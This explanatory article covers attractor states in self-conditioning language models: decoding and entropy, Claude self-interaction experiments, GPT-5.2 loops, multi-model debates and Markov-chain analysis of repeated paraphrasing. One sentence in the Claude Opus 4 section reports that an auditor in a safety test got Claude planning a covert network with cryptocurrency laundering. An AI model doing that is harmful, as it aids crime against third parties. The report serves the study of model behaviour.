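# Why language models conditioning on their own outputs fall into attractors

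## What does it mean for a language model to fall into an attractor?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. When most of its input is text it has already produced, its output often settles into a small number of patterns. Researchers call such a pattern an attractor, a term from the mathematics of systems that change over time. It may be a phrase that repeats endlessly, two messages that alternate, or only a recurring subject and tone.

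For example, *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a conversation between two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 that were asked to talk about climbing. They began with ordinary questions about bouldering and roped climbing, then discussed how a grade in one gym means something else in another, and then worked on a short line that would explain this to a stranger. One copy suggested a sentence, and the two repeated it back and forth unchanged until a shorter version replaced it: "Grades are local", followed by "Different gym, different scale". After that, each message was identical to the one before.

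### How a model produces text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The text it reads before producing the next token is its context, and it uses this context to give every token in its vocabulary a probability. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) use the context "So long and thanks for" and pretend that the vocabulary has only four words. "All" gets a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program picks one of these, say "all", adds it to the end of the context and runs the model again on the longer text, where "the" now has a probability of 0.77. Generating text this way, with each token drawn from a distribution that depends on all the text so far, is called autoregressive generation.

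From the second token it generates, every language model conditions on its own output. This is called self-conditioning, and its degree depends on how much of the context the model generated. In ordinary use, a person's questions and corrections make up a good part of the context, but in the climbing conversation, GPT-5.2 generated everything after the opening instruction.

There are several ways to pick the token. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely one. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The model first produces a score u for each token, and the program divides the scores by the temperature T before turning them into probabilities:

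p(i) = exp(u(i)/T) / Σ exp(u(j)/T)

A low temperature exaggerates the differences between scores, and as T approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. A high temperature flattens the differences.

Next-token entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, in bits. The formula, which the same textbook gives in its chapter *N-gram Language Models*, is H = −Σ p log₂ p. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Their negative logarithms are 1, 2 and 2, so the entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. A token that is certain gives 0 bits, and eight equally likely tokens give 3. Applied to the four-word example, the formula shows what temperature does:

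| Temperature | "all" | "the" | "your" | "that" | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 1.34 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 2.00 |

Greedy decoding always continues the same context in the same way, and Jurafsky and Martin note that it produces generic and often repetitive text. Unmodified sampling has the opposite fault. Each odd token is unlikely, but there are so many of them that the model often picks one and spoils the sentence. Randomness keeps a model out of loops only where the model is uncertain. If the context makes one token almost certain, sampling picks that token almost every time, and the result is hard to tell from greedy decoding.

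### From base model to assistant

Developers train a model in stages, and researchers disagree about which stage attractors come from. The first and longest stage produces a base model, which has learned only to predict text. The later stages, called post-training, turn the base model into an assistant.

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which continues the same next-token training on example prompts and answers. Preference training follows, using judgements of which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to those judgements and then train the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the pairs of answers directly. Many recent models then go through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics.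 *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains that the reward for these tasks comes from a fixed rule rather than a learned model of human preferences.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models that go through base training, then SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The team released the model from every stage, so anyone can run the same conversation on each one and see when a pattern appears. For the larger of the two sizes, base training took about 47 days and post-training about nine. The order of stages varies between models. Among those that *Represented but misread* (2026) compares, Apertus 1.5 goes through reinforcement learning before DPO, and one line of Olmo 3 goes straight from base training to reinforcement learning.

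Two complications affect any comparison of a base model with the assistant made from it. First, the base model may already have been trained on instruction data and worked reasoning, which Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included in the later part of base training. Second, base models are unstable when given only a question. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), a study of how alike models' answers are, therefore shows the base model three example exchanges first. This is reasonable, but the base model and the assistant then have different contexts.

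### Mode collapse and model collapse

Two other phenomena have similar names and also involve a loss of variety. In mode collapse, a trained model gives nearly the same answer each time someone asks it an open question. Each answer starts from a fresh context, so earlier answers are not fed back to the model. Model collapse happens when developers train models on text produced by earlier models. The rarer kinds of text, the tails of the original distribution, disappear over successive generations of models, as *Anchored or Drifting* (2026) recounts from earlier work.

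Model collapse changes the model's weights, the numbers set by training. Self-conditioning changes only the context, so a new conversation starts without the earlier text. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies repeatedly feeding text through a fixed model, makes the same distinction and adds that the variety of sentences could increase during this process.

The literature does not always distinguish mode collapse from model collapse. *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025) retrains a model on its own filtered answers and calls the resulting narrowing mode collapse, though this set-up is usually associated with model collapse. The model's answers became less varied but more often correct, which is a reasonable tradeoff for mathematics and programming.

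### Where attractors appear, and what they look like

The plainest setting is a model continuing a single text. The context only grows, and everything the model has produced stays in view.

In repeated rewriting, the model receives a text with an instruction such as "paraphrase this", and its output becomes the next input. If T(n) is the text after n rounds and P is one round of paraphrasing, then T(n+1) = P(T(n)). Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, ran eight models through 15 rounds of this on English sentences. Each version tended to resemble the one two rounds earlier, so the text alternated between two forms, although the researchers had expected increasingly varied wordings. In the basic experiment the model sees only the latest version, so it cannot have copied the earlier wording and must return to it because of how it rewrites.

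The climbing example belongs to a third setting, conversation, in which a script gives each participant's messages to the other as user messages. A conversation between two copies of one model is called self-play, and one between different models is called mixed-play. Both participants keep the whole exchange in context, so they can again copy from it. They are also prompted to reply to each message they receive.

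The process can also settle into different patterns. In a token loop, a word, phrase or paragraph repeats within one output. In a verbatim cycle, whole messages recur. An output that reproduces itself is a fixed point, and a short sequence of outputs that repeats in order is a limit cycle. GPT-5.2's climbing conversation ended in a fixed point, while Wang and colleagues' paraphrases come close to a limit cycle of length two.

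The loosest outcome is convergence of theme and style, which can happen without any sentence being repeated. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate copies of themselves for 20 turns and used another model to score the transcripts for various traits. Claude Haiku's debates turned into commentary on the conversation itself far more than the others did, with a score of 0.33 compared with 0.12 for the next-highest model. Semantic collapse is a narrowing of the meanings expressed, and it can happen even while the vocabulary keeps growing.

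Verbatim repetition is easy to detect. One reader of the LessWrong post did it by compressing the transcript files, since repeated text compresses well. A file of GPT-5.2 conversations shrank about elevenfold, and one from Trinity Large, a model with much more word-for-word repetition, shrank 57-fold. Convergence of theme is harder to detect because it requires a numerical representation of meaning or a judge, and the finding is only as reliable as the method used.

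### Two tests for an attractor

An attractor is a state, or set of states, that a process reaches from many starting points and returns to after small disturbances. The starting points that lead to it are its basin. For example, a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl from anywhere on the sides, and rolls back there after a nudge. Repetition alone does not make a state an attractor. A marble balanced on top of an upturned bowl also stays where it is, but a nudge sends it away for good.

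For language models, this means testing whether different starting points lead to the same place and whether the process returns there after a disturbance. When the program samples at random, few exact wordings will recur, so "the same place" has to mean a region where the output spends most of its time.

The climbing transcript alone passes neither test, because it is a single run and nobody interrupted the loop to see whether it would resume. Before GPT-5.2 settled on "Grades are local", it repeated a longer sentence that also looked settled for a few messages, so a loop that looks settled may still change.

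Ko and Geiping applied the first test. Their debates covered 20 controversial topics, and they subtracted each topic's average from their measurements to leave mostly differences in manner rather than subject matter. Conversations from different models began close together and drifted apart, each towards a region typical of its model. The same happened when the copies had neutral roles instead of opposing ones, and selected debates repeated with three random seeds ended in comparable regions.

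One of Ko and Geiping's statistics is weaker than it looks. They divide the average squared distance between a model's endpoints and those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of the model's own endpoints, and treat any value above one as a sign of separation. Every model scored between 1.50 and 4.08. But the average squared distance between two groups of points equals the sum of their spreads plus the squared distance between their centres, so the score cannot fall below one, and two groups with equal spread that overlapped completely would score two. The plotted paths and the repeated runs are better evidence of separation.

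The first test can also mislead if the model has severe mode collapse. Such a model may open every conversation in almost the same way, so its conversations could end alike even if nothing pulls them towards that ending. The test needs starts that actually differ, and changing the random seed may not be enough to produce them.

The best evidence for the second test comes from rewriting. Wang and colleagues altered 5% of the text after every round. They measured the two-round cycle as one minus the average edit distance between versions two rounds apart, so a perfect cycle scores 1. The score was 0.77 without alterations, 0.73 when they replaced words with synonyms, 0.66 with random insertions and deletions, and 0.62 when they swapped words around. The cycle weakened but mostly persisted: even at 0.62, versions two rounds apart differed by 0.38 on average, whereas a direct paraphrase differs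 from its source by about 0.68. However, Wang and colleagues kept the most probable of ten candidate paraphrases at each round, which already favours predictable wording.

The first test is harder to apply to rewriting. A paraphrase has to keep the original's meaning, so sentences about different things cannot converge on the same text and can share only the two-step cycle. A fairer test would start from several wordings of one sentence.

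Passing both tests would still not show what a model prefers, if it prefers anything. A commenter on the LessWrong post compared the process to someone who is already full but eats every crisp in the bowl. Small local tendencies can likewise carry a conversation somewhere that nothing in the system was aiming for.

### Five candidate mechanisms

Researchers have proposed five mechanisms, and more than one may be at work in the same conversation.

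- **Feedback towards predictable text:** likely tokens make the context more ordinary, which makes the next tokens more predictable still, until entropy is so low that the output hardly varies.
- **Copying circuits:** induction heads, attention components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote whatever followed it, could produce self-reinforcement, the rise in a phrase's probability each time it is repeated in the context.
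- **Narrowing by post-training:** training on preferred answers concentrates probability on a few styles and subjects, and the model falls back on these when nothing else directs it.
- **Amplification of small biases:** a slight lean in one message becomes part of the context for the next, which leans a little further.
- **Absence of outside input:** a conversation between copies lacks external grounding, meaning information that enters the context from outside the model, such as a user's message or a tool's result, and so nothing interrupts a pattern once it has formed.

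## What do different models settle into when left to run?

Anthropic found the best-known attractor in its model Claude Opus 4. For the model's system card, its report on how it tested the model, published in May 2025, Anthropic connected two copies of Opus 4 and gave them almost no direction, with prompts such as "You have complete freedom". It then analysed 200 of these conversations, each 30 turns long.

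### "Spiritual bliss" in Claude Opus 4

In 90% to 100% of the conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most conversations had turned to cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit, strings of emoji or blank messages. Anthropic named this last stage the "spiritual bliss" attractor and reported that it had emerged without intentional training. Ko and Geiping write that more than 90% of conversations went through the whole progression, but Anthropic gave that figure for talk about consciousness and said only that "most" conversations reached the bliss stage.

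The vocabulary was very uniform. "Consciousness" appeared in all 200 transcripts, 96 times on average, and "eternal" appeared in 99.5% of them. Emoji use varied much more. The spiral emoji averaged 15 uses per transcript, but five in six transcripts had none. A single transcript contained 2,725, about nine-tenths of the total.

When the copies could end the conversation, they ended it after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they typically stopped before the conversation turned spiritual. So spiritual bliss mostly appears when a conversation continues past the point where the model would have ended it.

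Anthropic also saw the spiritual bliss state in automated safety tests, where Claude had a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. About 13% of these interactions reached it within 50 turns. In one, where an auditor was trying to elicit dangerous behaviour, Claude began by planning a covert network with cryptocurrency laundering and ended with short lines of Buddhist vocabulary.

The first test of an attractor is whether different starts lead to the same place. The safety tests are better evidence on this than the 200 open conversations, because they started from quite different subjects and 13% still reached bliss within 50 turns. Since the other 87% did not, Opus 4 passes the first test only in part. The open conversations all began with versions of one invitation, which probably also hinted at the subject. In Anthropic's sample transcripts, the first message already greets another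 AI, so the instructions must have mentioned one, and two AIs with nothing to do might well discuss being AIs. Anthropic reported nothing relevant to the second test, which is whether the state returns after someone disturbs it.

### Later Claude models

For the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, Anthropic ran the experiment on several generations of Claude. Each model had 200 conversations of 30 turns, which opened with different phrasings of "You may act freely in this open-ended context". The table includes only the shares for which Anthropic gives numbers.

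| Model | Leading subject | Ending |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | Consciousness (72%) | – |
| Opus 4.1 | Consciousness | Spiritual bliss (32%) |
| Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself (50%) | – |
| Sonnet 4.6 | – | Single emoji (66%) |
| Opus 4.6 | How far the exchange is a performance (46%) | Single emoji (57%) |
| Mythos Preview | Uncertainty (50%) | Circular talk about being unable to end (55%) |

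The bliss ending disappears from the 4.5 generation onward. Emoji use also fell sharply, from an average of 1,306 per conversation for Opus 4.1 to 0.2 for Opus 4.5 and 37 for Mythos Preview. The set-up was the same for every model, so these differences must come from the models. The comparison cannot show whether Anthropic trained the bliss state away or it vanished as a side effect of other changes.

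The subject of these conversations changed less than the figures suggest, because the conversations were counted differently. The 2025 figure includes every conversation that discussed consciousness or the copies' own existence, while the 2026 analysis assigns each conversation one main subject. Consciousness is the main subject in fewer than 5% of Mythos Preview's conversations. Uncertainty is the main subject in half of them, but the uncertainty is about the model's own experience, and in a typical opening message, one copy asks the other what its experience is like. Most of these conversations would probably count as being about consciousness under the 2025 method.

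The endings changed more clearly, though many look like failed attempts to stop. In one Mythos Preview conversation, the copies wrote a sonnet together, said goodbye, and then kept promising to let the other's message be the last. The script requires a reply to every goodbye, so a model that has finished can only say goodbye again. Some conversations began with a small invented task, but the task structure faded within a few turns. Anthropic is unsure whether such patterns are personalities in any meaningful sense or just trained habits of style.

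These conversations don't properly test either condition, because their openings were again rephrasings of one sentence and nobody interrupted them. Even from these similar openings, 43% of Opus 4.6's conversations ended in something other than single emoji, so not every model has a single ending.

Haiku 4.5 is the exception, because Ko and Geiping tested it from a second set of starting points. In their debates on subjects such as the death penalty and school uniforms, Haiku 4.5 again stood out for commenting on the conversation itself. Two teams using very different prompts therefore found the same habit, which is good evidence for the first test.

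Mythos Preview's replies can also shrink to emoji when its partner is not a copy of itself. Anthropic had a user send it "hi" over and over. For about seven turns the model remarked on the repetition. It then began serial stories, number facts or newsletters, which grew more elaborate over 50 to 100 turns, and eventually its replies shrank to one or two emoji or a "hi". Like a second copy, though, a user who sends only "hi" adds almost nothing to the context.

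Anthropic's later *System Cards* for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) list no section on self-interactions in their tables of contents.

### GPT-5.2, Grok and Claude under the same prompts

The February 2026 LessWrong post with the climbing conversation compared models from several companies. Two copies of each model talked for 30 turns, starting from five prompts such as "Feel free to pursue whatever you want". The system prompt, a standing instruction given before the conversation, was "You are a helpful assistant".

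GPT-5.2 would turn a large question into a governance framework and then refine the procedures, in one case producing 15 articles and an annex. Grok 4.1 Fast began with concrete topics, drifted into a mixture of technical and mystical language that was often hard to follow, and spent roughly the last dozen turns on farewells. Claude discussed its own experience in increasingly elaborate metaphors, then spent the last 30% to 50% of the conversation saying goodbye as its messages shrank from paragraphs to single dashes. The released Olmo models covered varied subjects and had no consistent style, though some of their conversations fell into farewell loops.

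All five prompts amount to "talk about anything", so they barely test whether the starting point matters. The post's other runs had more varied starts, but there were only a few of each. GPT-5.2 still ended up polishing a formula when it started from climbing. In simulated threads on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, Claude again turned to consciousness after about 20 turns.

The author then tried to keep GPT-5.2 out of its usual pattern with a new system prompt that asked for natural conversation and forbade protocols, frameworks, numbered versions, code, decision trees and several other habits. The copies began by discussing why busy days can all feel alike. By turn 22 they had produced a branching procedure in which the reader picks two words and receives a ten-minute task, and they finished with a set of rules for drafting a paragraph.

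This is the closest the post comes to the second test, and GPT-5.2 did return to something like its old behaviour. But this was a single run, and the rule stayed in force throughout, which is different from disturbing the model and then letting it recover. The prompt may also have contributed to the result, because it listed decision trees and audit logs as forbidden and so kept those words in the context for the whole conversation.

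Three runs under the same prohibitions were given climbing as the subject and stayed on it. The copies of GPT-5.2 analysed in detail how one slip leads to the next, which the author saw as another form of the model's engineering habit. That interpretation seems weak, since technical talk is a reasonable response to a request to discuss climbing.

In two conversations, one of the models disturbed the loop by pointing it out, but neither pair left it for good. In the first, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 had fallen silent when one remarked that exchanging silence was just the loop in its final form. The other agreed, and they went back to saying goodbye. In the second, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok had invented a colour, written vows to it and performed a ritual. Sonnet pointed out that they were repeating their own outputs and suggested stopping. Grok agreed, but soon both were sending the same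 line of symbols.

The comparison has other weaknesses besides the small number of runs. One reader noticed that the Opus 4.5 copies seemed to treat the conversation as one between two AIs from the start, and suspected that the system prompt differed from the one reported. If so, the prompt partly supplied Claude's most common subject. The same reader questioned a conversation in which a copy of Opus 4.5 claimed near the end to have been human all along, which the author had seen only once. The reader thought the labels that mark human messages had caused this slip, and that the conversation would have carried on without the 30-turn limit. More generally, a conversation may not have settled by turn 30.

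### Debates on set topics

Ko and Geiping's June 2026 study varies the starting point far more. Each participant in a debate read an instruction to contribute opinions to an online forum, along with a reason to support or oppose a proposal. Both sides then received the same neutral opening message. An embedding model converted every reply into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. The endpoint was the last of 20 turns, except for Claude Opus 4.5, which ran for only 10 turns because of its cost.

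As described earlier, debates from different models began close together and drifted towards separate regions, including when both copies had a neutral role. The regions are wide, though. Ko and Geiping measured how much each model's replies varied between topics at the first and last turns. The variation fell to 60% of its initial value for Gemini Flash, 63% for GPT-4o mini and 87% for Qwen 3.5, but grew for the other five models.

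This matters for the first test, because an attractor should bring different starts together. In three of the eight models, debates on different topics do move closer together. In the other five, the debates move towards a region particular to the model but spread further apart from each other, which fits a looser sense of "attractor" than the mathematical one.

Ko and Geiping's separation score does not capture this well, because a model can score highly just because its region is small. Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini are each other's nearest neighbours, so both are the same distance from their nearest neighbour, yet Gemini Flash scores 4.08 and GPT-4o mini 2.05.

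The distance between the centres of the regions is a fairer measure, and it can be calculated from the published figures. For these two models the squared distance is about 0.08, while chance would produce about 0.01 if both had drawn their 20 endpoints from one shared region. For every model, the squared distance to the nearest other model is roughly five or more times what chance would produce. The models therefore end up in different places, even though the regions are broad.

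### When different models talk to each other

Pairing a model with a different one works as a standing disturbance: does it still go where it goes with a copy of itself? Ko and Geiping answer this with two measures. Let s(A) be the endpoint of model A in self-play and m(A) its endpoint on the same topic when it debates model B. Contraction measures how much closer the two models finish than they would have done separately:

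C = 1 − |m(A) − m(B)| / |s(A) − s(B)|

Contraction averaged 23.6% over 17 pairings, so the models moved closer but stayed mostly distinct. It ranged from 68.0% for GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 nano to −1.3% for Grok 4.1 with Gemini Flash, which ended slightly further apart.

Partnerward pull measures how far model A moves along the line from its own self-play endpoint to its partner's:

α = (m(A) − s(A)) · (s(B) − s(A)) / |s(B) − s(A)|²

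A value of 0 means A did not move along this line, and 1 means it went all the way. Claude Haiku had the lowest average, 0.266, and GPT-4.1 nano the highest, 0.665. Claude Haiku also moved each of its five partners more than they moved it, although the difference with Qwen 3.5 was only 0.042. Claude Haiku's partners began to comment on the conversation more, while partners of GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 became more flattering.

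The figure for GPT-4.1 nano is less reliable than it looks because the model appears in only one of the 17 pairings. The pull measure is also biased upwards. Any single self-play endpoint falls some distance from the model's average by chance, so a second debate would tend to end nearer the average even if the partner had no influence. The measure counts part of that shift as movement towards the partner. This raises the scores of models with highly variable endpoints the most, and GPT-4.1 nano and Nemotron, which rank first and second for pull, have the two widest regions of the models in these pairings. Gemini Flash ranks third, at 0.540, but has the narrowest region, so the bias cannot explain its result. Contraction does not have this bias and is the safer of the two measures.

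The models moved farther off the line between the two self-play endpoints than along it. Each model's average shift off the line was between 0.73 and 0.89 of the distance between those endpoints. Some of this is ordinary variation between debates, since in 384 dimensions almost any difference lies mostly off a given line. Still, knowing where two models go separately is not enough to predict where they will go together.

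Mixed pairs may also repeat themselves less. The reader who compressed the LessWrong transcripts found that six files from mixed pairs shrank three- to fourfold, while all but one of the self-play files shrank at least ninefold. The size of this gap is uncertain because compression also depends on file length, which the reader did not adjust for.

### Opinions did not simply become more extreme

Ko and Geiping also asked each model for its opinion after every turn, on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). In self-play with neutral roles, each model settled at its own level and stayed there. Grok 4.1 remained fairly supportive of the proposals, while Claude Haiku stayed a little below the midpoint. The writer Scott Alexander has suggested that the bliss state comes from a slight lean that grows with each exchange. Opinions would be an obvious place to see such growth,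 but it did not appear in these conversations.

Models also varied when they debated different models from assigned sides. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to soften towards neutrality whichever side they had. GPT models assigned to oppose a proposal sometimes became more supportive of it, and Grok stayed strongly supportive throughout. A model may therefore drift a long way towards its usual style while its stated views hardly change in the same conversation.

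### One model can have several attractors

What a model settles into can depend on how the conversation starts. Grok 4.1 rebutted the most and agreed the least of any model in Ko and Geiping's debates. In the LessWrong conversations, its Fast version ended in mystical farewells.

GPT-4o shows the same thing. One reader of the post ran two copies of it under the original set-up, and they produced ever longer guides to stakeholder engagement in education. The reader also had a transcript of GPT-4o talking to a persona with an elaborate spiritual style. GPT-4o had no persona instructions, yet it replied in the same style, with talk of stillness and sanctuary.

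Ko and Geiping also cite Bricknell (2026), who mapped attractor states in DeepSeek-V3, found distinct clusters, and could predict them from the input conversation. In the marble analogy, such a model has several bowls, and the opening messages determine which one the marble rolls into.

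## Does the mathematics of dynamical systems apply to text generation?

A dynamical system is a set of possible states together with a rule that gives the next state from the current one. Attractors, basins and cycles have exact definitions for such systems. Applying these definitions to a language model requires specifying the state and the rule.

### Greedy decoding must eventually repeat

The simplest case is a model with a sliding window, which reads only the most recent tokens, up to a fixed number. The state is the text in the window, and the rule is to run the model, choose a token, add it and drop the oldest one. Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models*, writes this out for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a window of 1,024. The number of possible full windows is 50,257 to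 the power of 1,024, or about 10^4,814.

Under greedy decoding, each window has exactly one successor. The number of possible windows is finite, so unless the model produces the end-of-text token, it must eventually return to an earlier window and repeat the same steps forever.

The proof allows a cycle of up to 10^4,814 tokens, so it doesn't explain why greedy decoding gets stuck in repetitive loops, although Pakniyat concludes that it does. A car's odometer is also deterministic and has finitely many states, but it repeats only after showing every mileage it can. Even if each window's successor were fixed at random, the first repeat would typically come after about 10^2,407 tokens, the square root of the number of windows, whereas real loops can appear within a few hundred.

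Many loops also begin before the theorem applies. Until the window is full, each context is one token longer than the last, so no state can occur twice. When GPT-2 repeats a phrase within its first 1,024 tokens, each repetition comes from a different context. The explanation for these loops must lie in what the model learned, in particular why it continues different contexts in the same way.

Shrinking the context window makes the system small enough to explore. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, gave 17 models only two tokens of context and counted how often they ended on a fixed point, a token that reproduces itself. A companion paper, *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026), widened the window for six models. With two tokens, between 22% and 70% of runs ended on a fixed point. With 16 tokens, no runs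 did in four of the models, and at most 10% did in a fifth model. The count covers only fixed points, so longer loops could still have been present. But fixed points found in a very short window can't be assumed to exist in an ordinary one.

### With sampling, an attractor is a region that is slow to leave

Sampling turns the deterministic rule into a Markov chain, a process in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) shows that with a finite window, this chain has a single stationary distribution, so in the long run it spends a fixed share of its time in each state, whatever text it began with. This is because the formula for turning scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero, so the model could in principle get from any full window to any other.

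Taken literally, this rules out separate attractors with their own basins. No loop can hold the process forever, and the opening prompt eventually makes no difference. But the prompt's influence can take a very long time to fade, and *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* finds that larger windows need more steps. If every token always had at least a one-in-a-million chance, the guaranteed minimum chance of getting from one particular 1,024-token window to another in 1,024 steps would be only 10^−6,144. So for a model that samples from the full distribution, an "attractor" can only mean a region that the process enters fairly easily and leaves slowly.

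Many programs don't sample from the full distribution, though. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Suppose a model is repeating a phrase and gives each next token of the phrase a probability of 0.95. Sampling from the full distribution would break the loop after about 20 tokens on average. With p set to 0.9, the phrase's next token reaches the threshold by itself, so the program never picks anything else and the loop never ends.

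*Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (2020) proves that a recurrent language model can always finish its text under full sampling but may run forever once the decoder cuts off unlikely tokens. The proof covers only recurrent networks, an older design, but any model can get stuck in a loop this way if the cut-off removes every token that leads out of it. Whether a loop is a true attractor can therefore depend on the decoding settings as well as the model.

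### A two-state example

In a Markov chain with two states, ordinary text and a loop, the loop can look like an attractor if the chain rarely leaves it. Let a be the chance per step of entering the loop from ordinary text and b the chance per step of leaving it. In the long run, entries and exits balance, so the share of time outside the loop times a equals the share inside times b. The share inside is therefore a/(a + b). With a = 0.01 and b = 0.001, this is 0.01/0.011, or about 91%. Each visit to the loop lasts 1,000 steps on average, compared with 100 steps of ordinary text between visits.

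If the process starts in ordinary text, the chance that it is in the loop after n steps is:

a/(a + b) × (1 − (1 − a − b)^n)

| Chance of entering | Chance of leaving | In the loop after 30 steps | In the loop in the long run | Average stay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 26% | 91% | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 23% | 50% | 100 |
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 3% | 91% | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 26% | 100% | for ever |

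A 30-step experiment gives nearly the same figure for a permanent trap, a loop that lasts 1,000 steps and a loop that lasts 100. It mostly measures how easily a process enters a loop. To learn how hard the loop is to leave, a researcher has to run the process much longer, or start it inside the loop and see how long it stays there.

The example also shows that a process can spend most of its time in a region without being strongly drawn to it. For simplicity, it assumes that the chance of leaving stays constant. If each repetition makes the next one more likely, the chance of leaving falls as the loop continues, and the process would spend a larger share of its time in the loop than in the example.

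### Repeated rewriting is the closest real case

Repeated rewriting fits the theory better than conversation does. If every call to the model contains only a fixed instruction and the latest version of the text, that version is the whole state, and it doesn't keep growing.

*Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* tested this with single sentences from books, film scripts and news. Under greedy decoding, the chains usually reached a fixed point or a short cycle within a few steps. Given "We begin with a prologue", Qwen2.5-7B repeatedly changed "begin" to "start" and back. This cycle is exact and very short compared with the number of possible sentences.

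The chains behaved quite differently with sampling. GPT-4o mini rephrased 450 sentences 500 times each, at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9. Between steps 451 and 500, 66% to 76% of the chains still produced at least one new sentence, depending on the source of the original sentences. Only 5% to 11% had narrowed to three versions or fewer.

The same study then fitted a Markov chain to the first half of each run, with one state for each sentence that came up at least five times (typically about ten sentences) and one state for all the others. According to the fitted chains, the process spends roughly two-thirds of its time on those frequent sentences. But the long-run shares from the fitted chains predicted the second half slightly worse than the first-half frequencies did, so most chains had not settled after 500 steps. The behavior is much more like a region the process keeps returning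 to than like a cycle.

Wang and colleagues found a more regular pattern in their paraphrasing experiment, which used 1,000 English sentences and 400 Chinese ones, with a temperature of 0.6 and a p of 0.9. On their score for two-round cycles, where 1 is a perfect cycle, Llama 3 70B reached 0.60 in English, GPT-4o mini 0.83 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86. The cycle also appeared in Chinese.

Wang and colleagues then tried to break the cycle:

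- **Prompts:** choosing at random among four paraphrasing prompts each round left the cycle in place. A more demanding prompt that asked for varied grammar lowered the score from 0.80 to 0.67.
- **Models:** alternating between GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B did not remove it either.
- **Temperature:** higher settings made the versions differ more, but the alternation persisted until the text became nonsense.
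- **Selection:** keeping a less probable candidate each round, instead of the most probable one as in the basic experiment, weakened the cycle, though the least probable candidates also strayed further from the original meaning.

The selection result helps explain why the two studies differ. Always keeping the most probable candidate makes the process more like greedy decoding, where short cycles are common. The studies also measure repetition differently. A chain can produce a new sentence at every step and still rate as highly repetitive by edit distance if only a word or two has changed.

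Similar cycles appeared in other tasks that a model can undo. Paraphrasing whole paragraphs scored 0.80, clarifying them 0.83, polishing them 0.86, making informal text formal 0.65, and translating back and forth 0.87. Wang and colleagues attribute the cycles to invertibility: if B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B, so the model can always return from B to A.

Similar scores can mean different things for these tasks. Translation alternates between two languages by design, so its score shows only that each round trip returns nearly the same text. Polishing can naturally end with a text that stops changing, which would score a perfect 1. Because a fixed point and a two-step cycle can get the same score, the evidence for alternation also depends on comparing neighbouring rounds.

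Invertibility makes a return possible, but it doesn't explain why a model returns instead of moving on to a third wording. The model probably returns because it strongly favors a few wordings and the instruction rules out repeating the current one, so the shortest possible cycle is two steps. In a further experiment, the model was also given the previous version and had to differ from both. The cycle grew to three steps, which supports this explanation.

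### Some instructions prevent settling

The instruction can also keep a process moving. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) ran an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model for 50 steps at a temperature of 0.8, starting from a sentence about music connecting people. Tacheny tested two prompts, one to make the text slightly more natural while keeping exactly the same meaning, and the other to summarise the text and then negate its main idea.

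Tacheny measured similarity of meaning with an embedding, adjusted to match human judgements. Under the rewriting prompt, consecutive versions had a similarity of 0.82 to 0.95, and similarity to the original levelled off near 0.75. A clustering procedure found two stable clusters, one up to step 18 and another from step 21 to the end. Under the negation prompt, the similarity of consecutive versions mostly varied between 0.2 and 0.6, similarity to the original stayed mostly below 0.2, and there were no clusters. Tacheny calls the first pattern contractive and the second exploratory.

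A contraction is a rule that brings any two states closer together by at least a fixed factor. Applying one repeatedly on a suitable space leads every starting point to the same fixed point. Testing for this requires comparing at least two starting points, and Tacheny used one. In the rewriting run, the text changed in small steps and stayed in one area, which is also what the model was prompted to do.

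The negation result has a different weakness. A cluster requires consecutive texts to have a similarity of at least 0.8, apart from brief exceptions, and a prompt that reverses the meaning each time makes that nearly impossible. A perfect alternation between a claim and its opposite would therefore count as exploration. Because similarity to the starting sentence is low, the text isn't regularly returning to it, but it could still be cycling between two other claims.

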